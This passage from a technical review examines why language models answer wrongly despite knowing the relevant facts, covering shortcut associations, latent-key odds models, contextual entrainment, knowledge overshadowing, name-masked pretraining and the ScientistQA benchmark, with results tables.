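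A contextual alignment score summarises each layer. It is the share of the retrieved words' total match that belongs to words consistent with the prompt. The score at the final layer had a correlation of −0.863 with whether the model made an error.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model calculates its answer from the same final-layer state. When that state matches "Musk" much better than "Ganor", the model will almost certainly answer "Musk". An earlier version of the paper also reports −0.863 for a differently defined score, which is another reason for caution.

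Replacing words in the prompt provides some causal evidence that particular words affect the outcome, but it doesn't show that training text is why. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the Musk error to frequent co-occurrence in training. This is plausible, but the model may just have had almost no information about Ganor. The researchers accept that their maps can change with the method of replacing words, and they recommend corroborating the maps with other evidence.

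### Which scientist brings the keyword to mind

Tong and colleagues tested for bindings more directly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 1,066 probe-known questions from ScientistQA, a dataset about pairs of similar scientists. The model had answered 612 correctly and 454 incorrectly.

They took keywords from the questions, such as an award or a university, and identified each keyword's "owner", the scientist whose profile it came from. They then asked the model to describe the owner and the rival separately. For each scientist and keyword, they used four prompts, sampled five responses to each, and counted how many of the 20 responses contained the exact keyword.

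The table gives the average percentage of responses that mentioned the keyword.

| Type of keyword | Wrong answers: owner | Wrong answers: rival | Right answers: owner | Right answers: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.4 | 7.8 | 38.5 | 6.5 |
| Award | 49.2 | 0.4 | 45.3 | 0.6 |
| Education | 31.2 | 2.6 | 35.1 | 1.3 |
| Field | 51.9 | 32.9 | 50.9 | 29.7 |
| Occupation | 19.8 | 11.7 | 23.1 | 8.4 |
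| Position held | 24.3 | 3.1 | 23.9 | 2.6 |

Awards had the widest gap, probably because award names are so specific. The gap was much narrower for fields, because a field such as chemistry can come up for either scientist. The result was weakest for occupations in the wrongly answered questions, where the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap ran from about 1 to 15 percentage points.

The gap was about as large for right answers as for wrong ones. The keyword appeared 5.9 times as often for its owner as for the rival when the answer was right, and 5.3 times as often when it was wrong. A strong link between a keyword and a scientist therefore does not show that an answer is wrong. The owner can as easily be the right candidate as the wrong one, and the test combines both cases.

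The test may also count correct knowledge as a misleading binding. Tong and colleagues describe the attributes as compatible with both scientists, which would make binding them to only one misleading. But according to their appendix, they kept only values that distinguished one profile from the other. If only one scientist won an award, a model that mentions it only for that scientist may simply know the facts. A stronger test would use keywords that are true of both scientists, as the record label is true of both musicians.

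The direction of the association also matters, because the test measures it from scientist to keyword, while answering a question requires going from keyword to scientist. Models that have learned "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". Sun and colleagues attribute this weakness, known as the reversal curse, to associations that work in only one direction. A model that mentions an award whenever it describes a scientist therefore won't necessarily name that scientist when given the award.

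### Words that gain probability by appearing in the prompt

A keyword can distract a model even if the model hasn't learned to link it to the entity. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models give a higher probability to almost any token that has already appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. When they put just the word "Asia" before a sentence about which continent Greece is on, Llama 3.1 8B gave "Asia" a higher probability than before, although "Europe" remained the more likely answer.

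Even random words became more likely answers when placed before a question, as "promotion" did before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh. Such words usually started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and could become 10 to 100 times more likely. Niu and colleagues found the effect in all five models they tested, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It was stronger when the added sentence was false.

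A later paper, *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), expresses the effect as a change in log-probability. For a word w that appears in an added context c before a question q, the change is

$$\Delta = \log p(w \mid c, q) - \log p(w \mid q).$$

Δ and Ψ are both logarithms of a ratio of probabilities, but Ψ compares inputs that contain a fragment with inputs in general, while Δ compares the same question with and without the added text.

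Niu and colleagues traced much of the effect to a small share of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that 36 of the 1,024 heads contributed strongly on questions about capital cities, and they set the output of those heads to zero. They told the model that Germany's capital was Moscow and asked for Nigeria's capital. Turning off the 36 heads moved "Berlin" from second to 53rd among the possible next tokens and "Moscow" from fourth to 68th, while most other abilities suffered only slightly. Other kinds of question involved different sets of heads, from about 3 to 11 per cent of the total.

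This is better causal evidence than a map of associations, because the researchers changed the suspected mechanism and the distraction largely disappeared. But entrainment explains a different kind of error. It favours words already in the prompt, so it can't account for "Elton John" appearing after a sentence about the Lion King. In the Clapton question, the model chooses between two names in the prompt, and entrainment should favour both.

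Entrainment is a more serious rival explanation when a prompt contains only the wrong name. For example, if a prompt falsely states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital, repetition alone could explain part of any increase in the probability that the model answers "Rome".

### Pretraining with the names hidden

Gottesman and colleagues focused on names partly because earlier research suggested that models build their knowledge around entity names more than individual tokens. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model never sees most of those names. They replaced names in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON74, which stayed consistent within a document but not between documents. A model could still learn how people and places relate within a passage, but had little chance to build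 associations with a particular person.

The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens and varied the share of detected names that they hid. The closed-book scores below are averages over two question sets, and the scores with supporting text are averages over four.

| Names hidden | Closed-book score | Score with supporting text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 43.1 |
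| 50% | 20.9 | 44.5 |
| 75% | 9.0 | 47.3 |
| 100% | 2.9 | 48.1 |

Even in the last row, some names remained, because the program that detected them missed an estimated 10 to 13 per cent of mentions.

Training appears to have caused the fall in closed-book scores. Cohen and colleagues normally hid the names in the test questions as well, which alone could explain much of the fall, since nobody could say from memory where PERSON74 was born. But they report the same score of 2.9 when the real names were left in.

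This experiment changes the training text, so it is good evidence that models need names to store and recall facts about entities. It is much weaker evidence about shortcuts, because hiding a name removes true facts along with misleading associations, and none of the tests paired a familiar keyword with a detail that contradicted it. The improvement with supporting text suggests that a model with fewer stored associations makes better use of the evidence it is given, but the models were small and the longest training run used only 20 billion tokens.

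The timing also mattered. Cohen and colleagues took a model that had already trained on ordinary text and continued its training with the names hidden. Its closed-book score fell only from 34.1 to 28.5, because it kept most of what it had learned about named entities.

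## Why the more frequent association can win

Tong and colleagues explain the Clapton error with a probability model in which the record label competes with the remark about the All-Stars. They adapted the model from a more general one by Hu and colleagues.

### From keys to odds

In this model, a prompt activates latent keys, which are unobserved cues, and each key leads to an answer. Several keys can be active at once with different weights. Let q stand for the phrases in the question that may favour one key over another, and z for the rest of the prompt, such as the instructions. The probability of an answer y is then a sum over the keys k:

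$$P(y \mid z,q)=\sum_k P(k\mid z,q)\,P(y\mid z,q,k).$$

The first factor is the weight of a key, and the second is the chance that the key produces the answer y.

Suppose the key that leads to Clapton has a weight of 0.65, the key that leads to Stewart has a weight of 0.35, and each always produces its own musician's name. The model then gives Stewart a probability of 35 per cent. If the model had learned too little about Stewart, and his key produced his name only half the time, that probability would fall to 17.5 per cent. Tong and colleagues assume that each key almost always produces its own answer, because they want to explain errors that occur even when the model has learned the relevant fact.

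Call the right answer y<sub>r</sub> and its key k<sub>r</sub>, and the wrong answer y<sub>w</sub> and its key k<sub>w</sub>. If all other keys have negligible weight and neither key produces the other's answer, the probability of each answer is roughly the weight of its key. The odds of the right answer against the wrong one are therefore the ratio of the two weights. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, splits this ratio in two:

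$$\frac{P(y_r\mid z,q)}{P(y_w\mid z,q)}\approx\frac{P(k_r\mid z,q)}{P(k_w\mid z,q)}=\frac{P(k_r\mid z)}{P(k_w\mid z)}\times\frac{P(q\mid z,k_r)}{P(q\mid z,k_w)}.$$

Training frequency has not come in yet, and it takes two further assumptions to bring it in. One is that the surrounding prompt z favours neither key, so their starting weights follow π(k), the frequency of each key in pretraining. The other is that the question's phrases favour a key to the extent that they occurred with it in pretraining. This gives Proposition 1 of Tong and colleagues:

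$$\frac{P(y_r\mid z,q)}{P(y_w\mid z,q)}\propto\frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)}\times\frac{P_{\text{pre}}(q\mid k_r)}{P_{\text{pre}}(q\mid k_w)}.$$

The first fraction is the prior ratio and the second is the likelihood ratio. A wrong answer can win because its key was more common in training, because the question's phrases are more strongly associated with that key, or both.

The proportionality sign stands for an unknown constant, so we can't tell from frequencies alone which musician the model will name. The formula does predict that the odds will shift towards Clapton if his link with the label becomes more frequent.

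The assumption about phrases is also a poor fit for the remark about the All-Stars. If only co-occurrence mattered, the band's name would favour Clapton, so both clues would support the wrong answer. The remark can help Stewart only if the language model takes the word "not" into account.

The meaning of "key" is also unclear. Hu and colleagues sometimes use the term for the two candidates and sometimes for a cue such as a distance. Tong and colleagues describe a key as something that retrieves the relation behind an answer. Neither paper identifies a key inside a network or counts how often one occurs in a real pretraining corpus.

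### A worked example

Invented numbers show how the competition works. Suppose that, before the model takes any clue into account, its prior favours Clapton by 1.5 to 1. The label favours him by 5 to 1, and the remark about the All-Stars favours Stewart by 4 to 1. If the two phrases act independently, which real phrases often don't, the ratios multiply. The odds of Stewart against Clapton are

$$\frac{1}{1.5}\times\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{4}{1}=0.533.$$

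The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is 0.533 / 1.533, or about 35 per cent. The table repeats the calculation with phrases left out.

| Clues in the question | Odds of Stewart against Clapton | Probability of Stewart |
|---|---|---|
| Label and remark | 0.533 | 35% |
| Remark only | 2.667 | 73% |
| Label only | 0.133 | 12% |
| Neither | 0.667 | 40% |

In this example, the remark nearly triples the probability the model gives Stewart, from 12 to 35 per cent. Clapton is still more likely because the label and the prior together favour him by 7.5 to 1. Removing the label alone makes Stewart, the right answer, more likely than Clapton.

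A misleading label doesn't always produce an error. If the label favoured Clapton by only 2 to 1, Stewart would be ahead with 57 per cent. This may be why Tong and colleagues found strong links between keywords and scientists for right answers as well as wrong ones.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The prior contributes −0.41, the label −1.61 and the remark +1.39, for total log-odds of −0.63. If the phrases are independent, deleting the label raises the total by 1.61 whatever else the question contains. The wrong-minus-right answer margin is on a similar scale. If both names had two tokens, it would be half the log-odds with the sign reversed, or +0.31 for the full question and −0.49 without the label.

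### A theorem in which the evidence has no effect

The version by Hu and colleagues adds a step in which a key retrieves a task, roughly the relation or kind of reasoning that the model applies. The key and the task together then produce the answer. The prior for a key and a task is π(k,t) = π(k) × π(t|k), the frequency of the key times the frequency of the task among occurrences of that key.

The model can go wrong at either step. In one example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The model goes wrong if the short distance, a common cue for walking, outweighs the need to bring the car. In another example, the model has to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". It may still answer "Einstein", because his name is so closely associated with the theory that the association outweighs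 the "not".

Their shortcut-dominance theorem concerns the odds of the wrong answer against the right one, the reverse of the order in Proposition 1. With z now standing for the whole prompt, it reads

$$\frac{P(y_w\mid z)}{P(y_r\mid z)}\gtrsim\frac{\pi(k_w,t_w)}{\pi(k_r,t_r)}\times\frac{P(y_w\mid z,k_w,t_w)}{P(y_r\mid z,k_r,t_r)}\gtrsim 1,$$

where the wavy inequality means "at least about". The two papers make similar assumptions about everything except the effect of the prompt.

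| Subject | Tong and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Other keys | Only two keys have appreciable weight | The same |
| Separate answers | Neither route produces the other's answer | The same |
| Knowledge | Each key almost always produces its own answer | The shortcut is at least as likely to produce its answer as the correct route is to produce the right one |
| Tasks | Each key leads to a single task | Each key can lead to either of two tasks |
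| Effect of the prompt | The surrounding text favours neither key, but the question's phrases can | Nothing in the prompt changes the balance between the two keys or between the two tasks |

The last assumption in the right-hand column is very strong. Taken literally, it means the model would favor Clapton over Stewart whether the question excluded members of the All-Stars or asked for one. The diagnostic evidence would have no effect, which in the worked example means changing the remark's ratio from 4:1 to 1:1. Hu and colleagues also define the shortcut as the more frequent path, so once the prompt can't affect which path wins, the shortcut wins almost by definition.

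Even then the theorem needs one more condition, because its proof omits a factor that can reverse the result. Suppose both keys are equally common. The shortcut key leads to each of the two tasks half the time. The correct key leads to the correct task 2 per cent of the time, to the shortcut task 0.1 per cent of the time, and otherwise to unrelated tasks. The theorem compares 50 per cent with 2 per cent, which puts the shortcut ahead by 25 to 1. But the assumptions rule out unrelated tasks, so the correct task's share rises to 2 / 2.1, or 95 per cent. Compared with the shortcut's 50 per cent, that puts the correct path ahead by 1.9 to 1.

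Hu and colleagues intend the strong assumption only for candidates that rarely appeared together in pretraining, where the model had no chance to learn how context separates them. They expect the model to make better use of the prompt when the candidates often appeared together. Counting how often each pair appeared together could test this, but they did not do so.

They also give a weaker version in which evidence has a limited effect. The prompt multiplies the prior weight of each path by a factor between 1/B and B, where B is at least 1. If S is the set of shortcut paths and F the set of paths that respect the question's constraints, then

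$$\frac{P(S\mid z)}{P(F\mid z)}\ge\frac{1}{B^2}\times\frac{\pi(S)}{\pi(F)},$$

where π(S) and π(F) are the total prior weights of the two sets. With B = 2, a prompt can at most double the weight of the correct paths and halve that of the shortcuts, which shifts the ratio by a factor of 4. A shortcut is therefore certain to keep the greater weight only if its prior advantage is above 4 to 1. With B = 10 it would need an advantage of more than 100 to 1. Below the threshold, either side can win.

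This is much more believable than a prompt having no effect, but it is harder to test because Hu and colleagues did not measure B or the priors for any real question.

### How far prompts change the balance

Their own results are evidence against the strong assumption as a general rule. When they put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors. The candidates and their frequencies in the training text were the same, so the added text must have changed the models' answers. These results don't show what happens when a model has to recall the deciding facts from memory.

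Coin-flip experiments measure the effect of evidence more exactly, because the correct degree of belief is known. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave models sequences of flips from a biased coin. The models often started with a bias of their own, but they broadly followed Bayes' rule as the flips accumulated. Their remaining errors came mainly from this starting bias, not from faulty updating.

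*BayesBench* (2026) used sequences of 100 flips from coins that landed heads 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. For someone who starts with no view about the coin, the right probability of heads after h heads in t flips is (h + 1) / (t + 2), so 75 heads in 100 flips gives about 75 per cent. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 50 per cent, and those of larger models often went too far towards 0 or 100 per cent.

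Both studies show that a prompt can change a model's preferences by roughly sensible amounts. But a coin experiment repeats the same kind of evidence dozens of times, while the Clapton question has only one remark, which contains a negation.

There is also good evidence that a prior can affect a model's answer even when the prompt fully determines the correct one. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would be sensitive to how probable an answer is as a piece of text, even on tasks with only one correct output. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested this on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Accuracy was 92 per cent when the decoded message was the most probable kind of text and 47 per cent when it was the least probable.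 The prior had a large effect, but o1 still decoded nearly half of the least probable messages correctly, so the prompt can override the prior.

It is less clear what the prior consists of. If the keys are the candidates themselves, the natural prior is how often each person appears in the training text, and it should matter most when the model has no other basis for choosing. In some of Hu and colleagues' questions, a model's answers to the two short factual questions did not distinguish between the scientists. In these cases, the models chose the more famous scientist only 45 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the model. So if a prior drives these choices, it isn't fame, at least as measured with Wikipedia data.

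### Changing the frequency in an experiment

To test whether frequency causes a preference, Tong and colleagues controlled the frequencies in the training text. They invented 50 pairs of people, along with institutions, awards and societies, and wrote 40 training sentences about each person.

For each pair of people, the training text included two institutions, B and F. At the lowest setting, each person appeared with each institution in 2 sentences. At the highest, one person appeared with B in 28 sentences and with F in 2, and the other person had the reverse. The remaining sentences stated a neutral fact, so nobody was mentioned more often overall.

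The test prompt contained a question that only one of the two people fitted, and short biographies of both that supplied the facts needed to answer it. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, either B or F, so the institution could not help distinguish the two people. The training text linked B with the wrong person and F with the right one.

Tong and colleagues calculated the wrong-minus-right answer margin with each institution and took the difference:

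$$u_\Delta=m_B-m_F.$$

A positive value means the model leaned further towards the wrong person when the prompt mentioned B. The table gives the average over three runs. The slope is the increase in u<sub>Δ</sub> from the lowest setting to the highest along a straight line fitted through all five settings.

| Model | 2 against 2 sentences | 15 against 2 | 28 against 2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
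| Qwen2.5-3B | .028 | .131 | .232 | .221 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .002 | .014 | .064 | .054 |
| Ministral-3-3B | .013 | .095 | .564 | .531 |

All nine runs had a positive slope, but the size of the effect varied a lot. Undoing the logarithm gives the ratio of the wrong name's typical probability per token to the right name's. At the highest setting, this ratio was 76 per cent higher with B than with F for Ministral, but only 7 per cent higher for Llama.

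Tong and colleagues controlled the experiment well. They restarted from the original model for every setting and run, used the same people and test prompts throughout, and averaged over both orders of the biographies. They wrote some training sentences with the person first and others with the institution first. With equal exposure, the difference was close to zero in all three models. Unequal exposure had an effect even though the prompt contained the deciding facts.

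This is therefore convincing evidence that the frequency of an association can cause a preference, but much weaker evidence that pretraining frequency causes errors like the Clapton one. Tong and colleagues continued training finished models with three billion parameters, and changed only the last four blocks of layers and a final scaling step. At the highest setting, 70 per cent of the sentences about a person concerned one institution, which is far more lopsided than most real biographies. They report changes in the margin, but not how many right answers became wrong.

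Their interpretation of the experiment as a test of the prior ratio is also open to question. The experiment kept the number of sentences about each person fixed and varied how often a particular institution appeared with that person, which is closer to changing the likelihood ratio. Proposition 1 multiplies the two ratios, so the result supports their product without showing that the prior has a separate effect.

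An independent experiment, *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025), changed the answers of Qwen2.5 models by training them further on statements about well-known facts, some of which were false. For the capital of France, for example, the false answer was Marseille. The models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of the statements were false, 27 to 33 per cent when half were false, and more than 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were false.

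When the new text was evenly split, the models did not favour the false answers. This is what one would expect if the original training still influenced them. But their answers changed most on common, concrete facts and stayed comparatively stable on specialised ones. This is hard to explain with a simple prior, which should protect the best-established facts. The experiment also differs from the Clapton case because the new text contained outright falsehoods, whereas a shortcut can come from text that is entirely true.

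A model's choice between competing answers depends on more than their frequency. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), the training text contained each problem twice, once with the correct answer and once with a false one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct answer half the weight. Models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters ranged from about 5 points above that level to about 7 below it, depending on whether the false answers followed a learnable rule.

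### Knowledge overshadowing

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* explains similar errors without referring to latent keys. One of its examples uses the phrases "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day", but overshadowing leads the model to complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

Let X be the words that the two statements share ("Happy"), a and b the words that distinguish the common statement from the rare one ("New" and "Groundhog"), and Y<sub>a</sub> the common answer ("Year"). The relative hallucination rate is

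$$R=\frac{p(Y_a\mid X,b)}{p(Y_a\mid X,a)}.$$

R is how often the model wrongly gives the common answer to the rare prompt, divided by how often it correctly gives that answer to the common prompt. If the figures were 45 and 90 per cent, R would be 50 per cent. The division corrects for how well the model has learned the common statement, but R does not measure whether it has learned the rare one.

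Overshadowing and the latent-key model differ in how they treat the evidence. Under full overshadowing, the distinguishing words make almost no difference, which corresponds to a ratio of 1:1 in the worked example. The remark in that example had a ratio of 4:1, but the answer it supported still lost. A model can therefore answer wrongly because it ignored the evidence or because a stronger association outweighed it.

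To measure the effect of frequency, the researchers trained models on sequences of random tokens that followed the same pattern. The common statements outnumbered the rare ones by 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 to 1. R rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of this popularity ratio P:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}.$$

Here α sets the steepness of the line, and P<sub>c</sub> is the ratio at which the predicted rate is zero. According to this log-linear law, every doubling of the popularity ratio adds the same amount to the hallucination rate, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 raises the rate as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1.

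The paper reports a law of the same form for relative length, which is the total length of the shared and distinguishing words divided by the length of the distinguishing words. In an informal example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, said a dead cat in Schrödinger's box had a 0 per cent chance of being found alive. When a longer description of the box made "dead" a smaller part of the prompt, it answered 50 per cent.

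The popularity law can only hold over a limited range, because a line that keeps rising will eventually pass 100 per cent. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, the earlier paper from the same group, already shows the rise slowing. In a similar test with random tokens, the hallucination rate of a one-billion-parameter model was 38.9 per cent at a ratio of 10:1, 80.3 at 25:1, 94.7 at 50:1 and 99.5 at 100:1. The increase per doubling of the ratio fell from about 31 percentage points to 14 and then to 5.

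### Testing the law on ordinary sentences

The researchers then used the lines fitted to random tokens to predict hallucination rates in models that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on invented facts in English. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0 per cent of the actual rate, so if the true rate were 50 per cent, a typical prediction would be 46 or 54 per cent.

The design of the English tasks limits what we can conclude from the result. In one set of training examples, the model had to give the locations of six events. The answer was Dubai for five of them and Istanbul for the sixth, a company's move from Paris to London. Nothing about the move points to Istanbul, so a model can answer correctly only by memorising the example, and Dubai is a sensible guess if it hasn't. Each task also had only ten such sets per popularity ratio, with one rare statement in each.

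The law is therefore better evidence about how models learn rare exceptions than about why they fail to use available information, such as the remark about the All-Stars.

There is little evidence from real training text. Both papers compare OLMo-7B's answers to a handful of questions with counts from Dolma. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The counts were 431 for the common combination and zero for the rare one, so a lack of training data on the rare combination would explain the error as well as the frequency imbalance would. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model answered "Albert Einstein". The counts for the positive and negative versions were 11,365 and 7,265, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1, so trouble with the word "not" is a more likely cause than frequency.

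*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* also offers a theoretical explanation. A mathematical upper limit on the model's error for the common pattern falls as the number of examples of that pattern grows. The researchers infer that the model learns the pattern so well that it extends it to cases where it doesn't apply. This inference remains a hypothesis because the limit doesn't cover errors on the rare statements.

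### Do larger models overshadow more?

Both papers conclude that larger models are more prone to overshadowing. The proposed reason is that a larger model compresses its training text more efficiently and so absorbs rare statements into common patterns. The models tested range from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

The earlier paper's results for random tokens are less clear. The table shows hallucination rates in per cent, and the average also includes the ratios 25:1 and 50:1.

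| Model | Parameters | 10:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 72.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 76.6 | 98.3 | 88.8 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 78.5 | 100.0 | 90.3 |
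| Mistral | 7 billion | 74.3 | 100.0 | 90.6 |

The five Pythia models are the fairest comparison because they belong to one family. Their average barely changes between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, then rises by about 4 points. At 100:1, the smallest model has a higher rate than the largest.

Most of the apparent growth comes from comparing different model families, which also differ in training text and design. Phi-2 and the largest Pythia model are the same size, yet their averages differ by 6.6 points, more than the difference between the smallest and largest Pythia models. The English tasks have the same problem. On the negation task at 100:1, the rate was 41.7 per cent for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 83.0 per cent for Llama-2 with 7 billion, but there was no larger Pythia model for comparison.

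The training sets were also tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in ordinary pretraining. The later paper gives the size of its random-token set as 1.96 million tokens in one place and 19.6 million in another. How a model with billions of parameters memorises such a small set may be weak evidence of how it learns from a real corpus.

Other studies mostly suggest the opposite. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) trained models on structured facts and found that, for a fixed amount of data, larger models that trained for longer tended to hallucinate less. Adding data raised the hallucination rate because there were more facts to memorise. Likewise, only the two largest OLMo-2 models learned to compare country areas properly.

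Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested a much wider range of sizes. They asked models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and used an automated system to check the references. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality}=\sigma(\alpha\log_{10}N+\beta\log_{10}S+\gamma),$$

where N is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Quality rose with both size and topic frequency, which together explained 60 per cent of the variation.

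Smith and colleagues' explanation conflicts with the compression argument. They propose that a network stores more associations than it has separate directions for, so the associations overlap and interfere with one another. A larger network has more room, which reduces the overlap and makes rare facts easier to retrieve. They present the formula as consistent with the data, but the fit doesn't prove their explanation.

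Better recall doesn't rule out stronger shortcuts, because listing references doesn't require a model to choose between a familiar association and a detail that excludes it. A result from Churina and colleagues also weakly supports the original claim. When they trained models mostly or entirely on false statements, their largest model, with seven billion parameters, had the highest rate of false answers, about 64 per cent.

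## Wrong answers from models that know the facts

The latent-key models describe a language model that has the information it needs but still answers wrongly. To test them, researchers need evidence that the language model had that information. They can put the facts in the prompt or ask the model about each fact separately.

### Judging an inference by its conclusion

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested models on questions that could be answered from the prompt alone. They gave models two statements and asked whether the first implied the second. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas. They then replaced the verb phrase in the first statement with a randomly chosen one and kept the names, as in "George Bush resided in Texas". The new statement rarely implies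 the conclusion, so a model that relied on the prompt would nearly always answer no.

The researchers also asked each model whether the conclusion was true on its own. GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted 41.3 per cent of the random pairs when it labelled the conclusion true, and 18.8 per cent when it did not. Two other large models of the time, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, were also about twice as likely to make this mistake when they labelled the conclusion true. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its two rates only to 39.0 and 17.6 per cent. In a manual check, 9.6 per cent of the random statements did imply the conclusion, which is probably too few to explain the gap.

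Names had a large effect even though they were irrelevant to the logic. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3 per cent of the valid inferences with the original names, but 66.5 per cent when these were replaced with rare names of the same type and 55.3 per cent when they were replaced with common ones. Models recall facts better about common entities, but here common names made new inferences harder.

The frequency of the wording also mattered. With the names hidden, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference when its first statement used a rarer verb phrase than its conclusion. Favouring inferences from rarer to more common wording often gives the right answer, because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they imply. For example, "sprint" implies "run", but not the reverse. A follow-up paper, *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*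 (2024), tries to exploit the bias towards familiar conclusions by having the model write factual variants of a question and using its answers as extra evidence.

Ignorance can't explain these errors, because the task didn't require the model to recall any facts. However, they only partly match the Clapton error, because the misleading memory was of a whole statement. McKenna and colleagues also measured the statement's familiarity by asking the model, rather than counting anything in the training text.

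### Misleading names in a chain of clues

In *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked models to identify an unnamed person or thing from a chain of clues. In the simplest version of one question, the answer was the actor who produced the film "Gardener of Eden" and appeared in "J. Edgar". ChatGPT correctly named Leonardo DiCaprio, but it also named him almost every time the prompt contained only the two titles and the word "actor", so it may not have checked either clue. When the researchers replaced "J. Edgar" with a description that took more steps to work out, ChatGPT answered "Adam Sandler". The researchers suspect that it associated "Eden" with "Adam".

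The EUREQA dataset has 2,991 questions with one to five steps. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly answered 76.0 per cent of the one-step questions and 61.9 per cent of the hard five-step ones. If errors had built up independently at each step, accuracy would have fallen to about 25 per cent at five steps. The much smaller fall is some evidence that GPT-4 was not working through the steps in order, although the steps may also have differed in difficulty.

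The researchers examined 20 of GPT-4's wrong answers and found that 16 went wrong at an intermediate step. In one, GPT-4 took "founder of a rocket company" to mean Elon Musk when the right answer was Jeff Bezos. This resembles the Clapton error because the description fits both men.

The evidence that the models knew the facts is mixed. The researchers kept a question only if ChatGPT answered "yes" when asked whether each statement behind it was correct. All of those statements were true, so a model that said "yes" to everything would have passed. The researchers ran this check only on ChatGPT, not on GPT-4.

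In a second, more informative test, the researchers added database entries for the names and relations in 300 five-step questions. Each entry had up to 20 candidates, always including the right one. GPT-4 scored 62.0 per cent, almost the same as before, so missing facts were probably not the main obstacle. But the model still had to choose the right candidate at every step, and it could choose wrongly without any misleading association. Two doctoral students averaged 95 per cent on 50 of the questions, but they could search the database as they worked.

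### How ScientistQA works

Hu and colleagues wanted a simpler task in which one fact decides the answer. They began with profiles of 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages, listing details such as field, awards and education. They removed the names, used an embedding model to turn each profile into a list of numbers, and compared the lists.

Two sparse profiles can look alike just because both say "physicist". To allow for this, the researchers multiplied the similarity of each pair by a penalty:

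$$s(A,B)=\text{similarity}(A,B)\times\frac{n}{n+7},$$

where n is the number of attributes in the shorter profile and 7 is the median for all the scientists. A pair with n = 7 keeps half of its similarity, and a pair with n = 21 keeps three quarters. From about 41 million possible pairs, they kept 2,958 with the highest scores.

For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that broadly fitted both scientists, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them. ChatGPT screened the results for faults, and a final check removed 33 more questions, leaving 2,925.

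One question concerns Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, a physicist known for his work on string theory. It describes a theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who gave the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lectureship and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society. These details fit both men, but the final detail is that the scientist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein did, so the answer is Witten.

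The researchers asked the model two yes-or-no questions, called probes, about the deciding facts: whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. They asked each one in a separate conversation so the model could not use one answer to work out the other. In the main test, the model saw only the description and the two names and could not search the web.

### How often the models failed

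The table shows the results in per cent. DeepSeek V3.2 has modes with and without reasoning, while the other models have low and high settings.

| Model | Reasoning | Errors | Both probes right | Errors when both probes right | Share of errors with both probes right | Share of errors with both probes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9 | 76.3 | 19.0 | 60.7 | 1.3 |
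| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2 | 86.3 | 2.6 | 36.3 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2 | 59.5 | 34.5 | 55.1 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6 | 79.3 | 6.0 | 45.3 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5 | 97.1 | 2.0 | 78.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1 | 97.7 | 2.6 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
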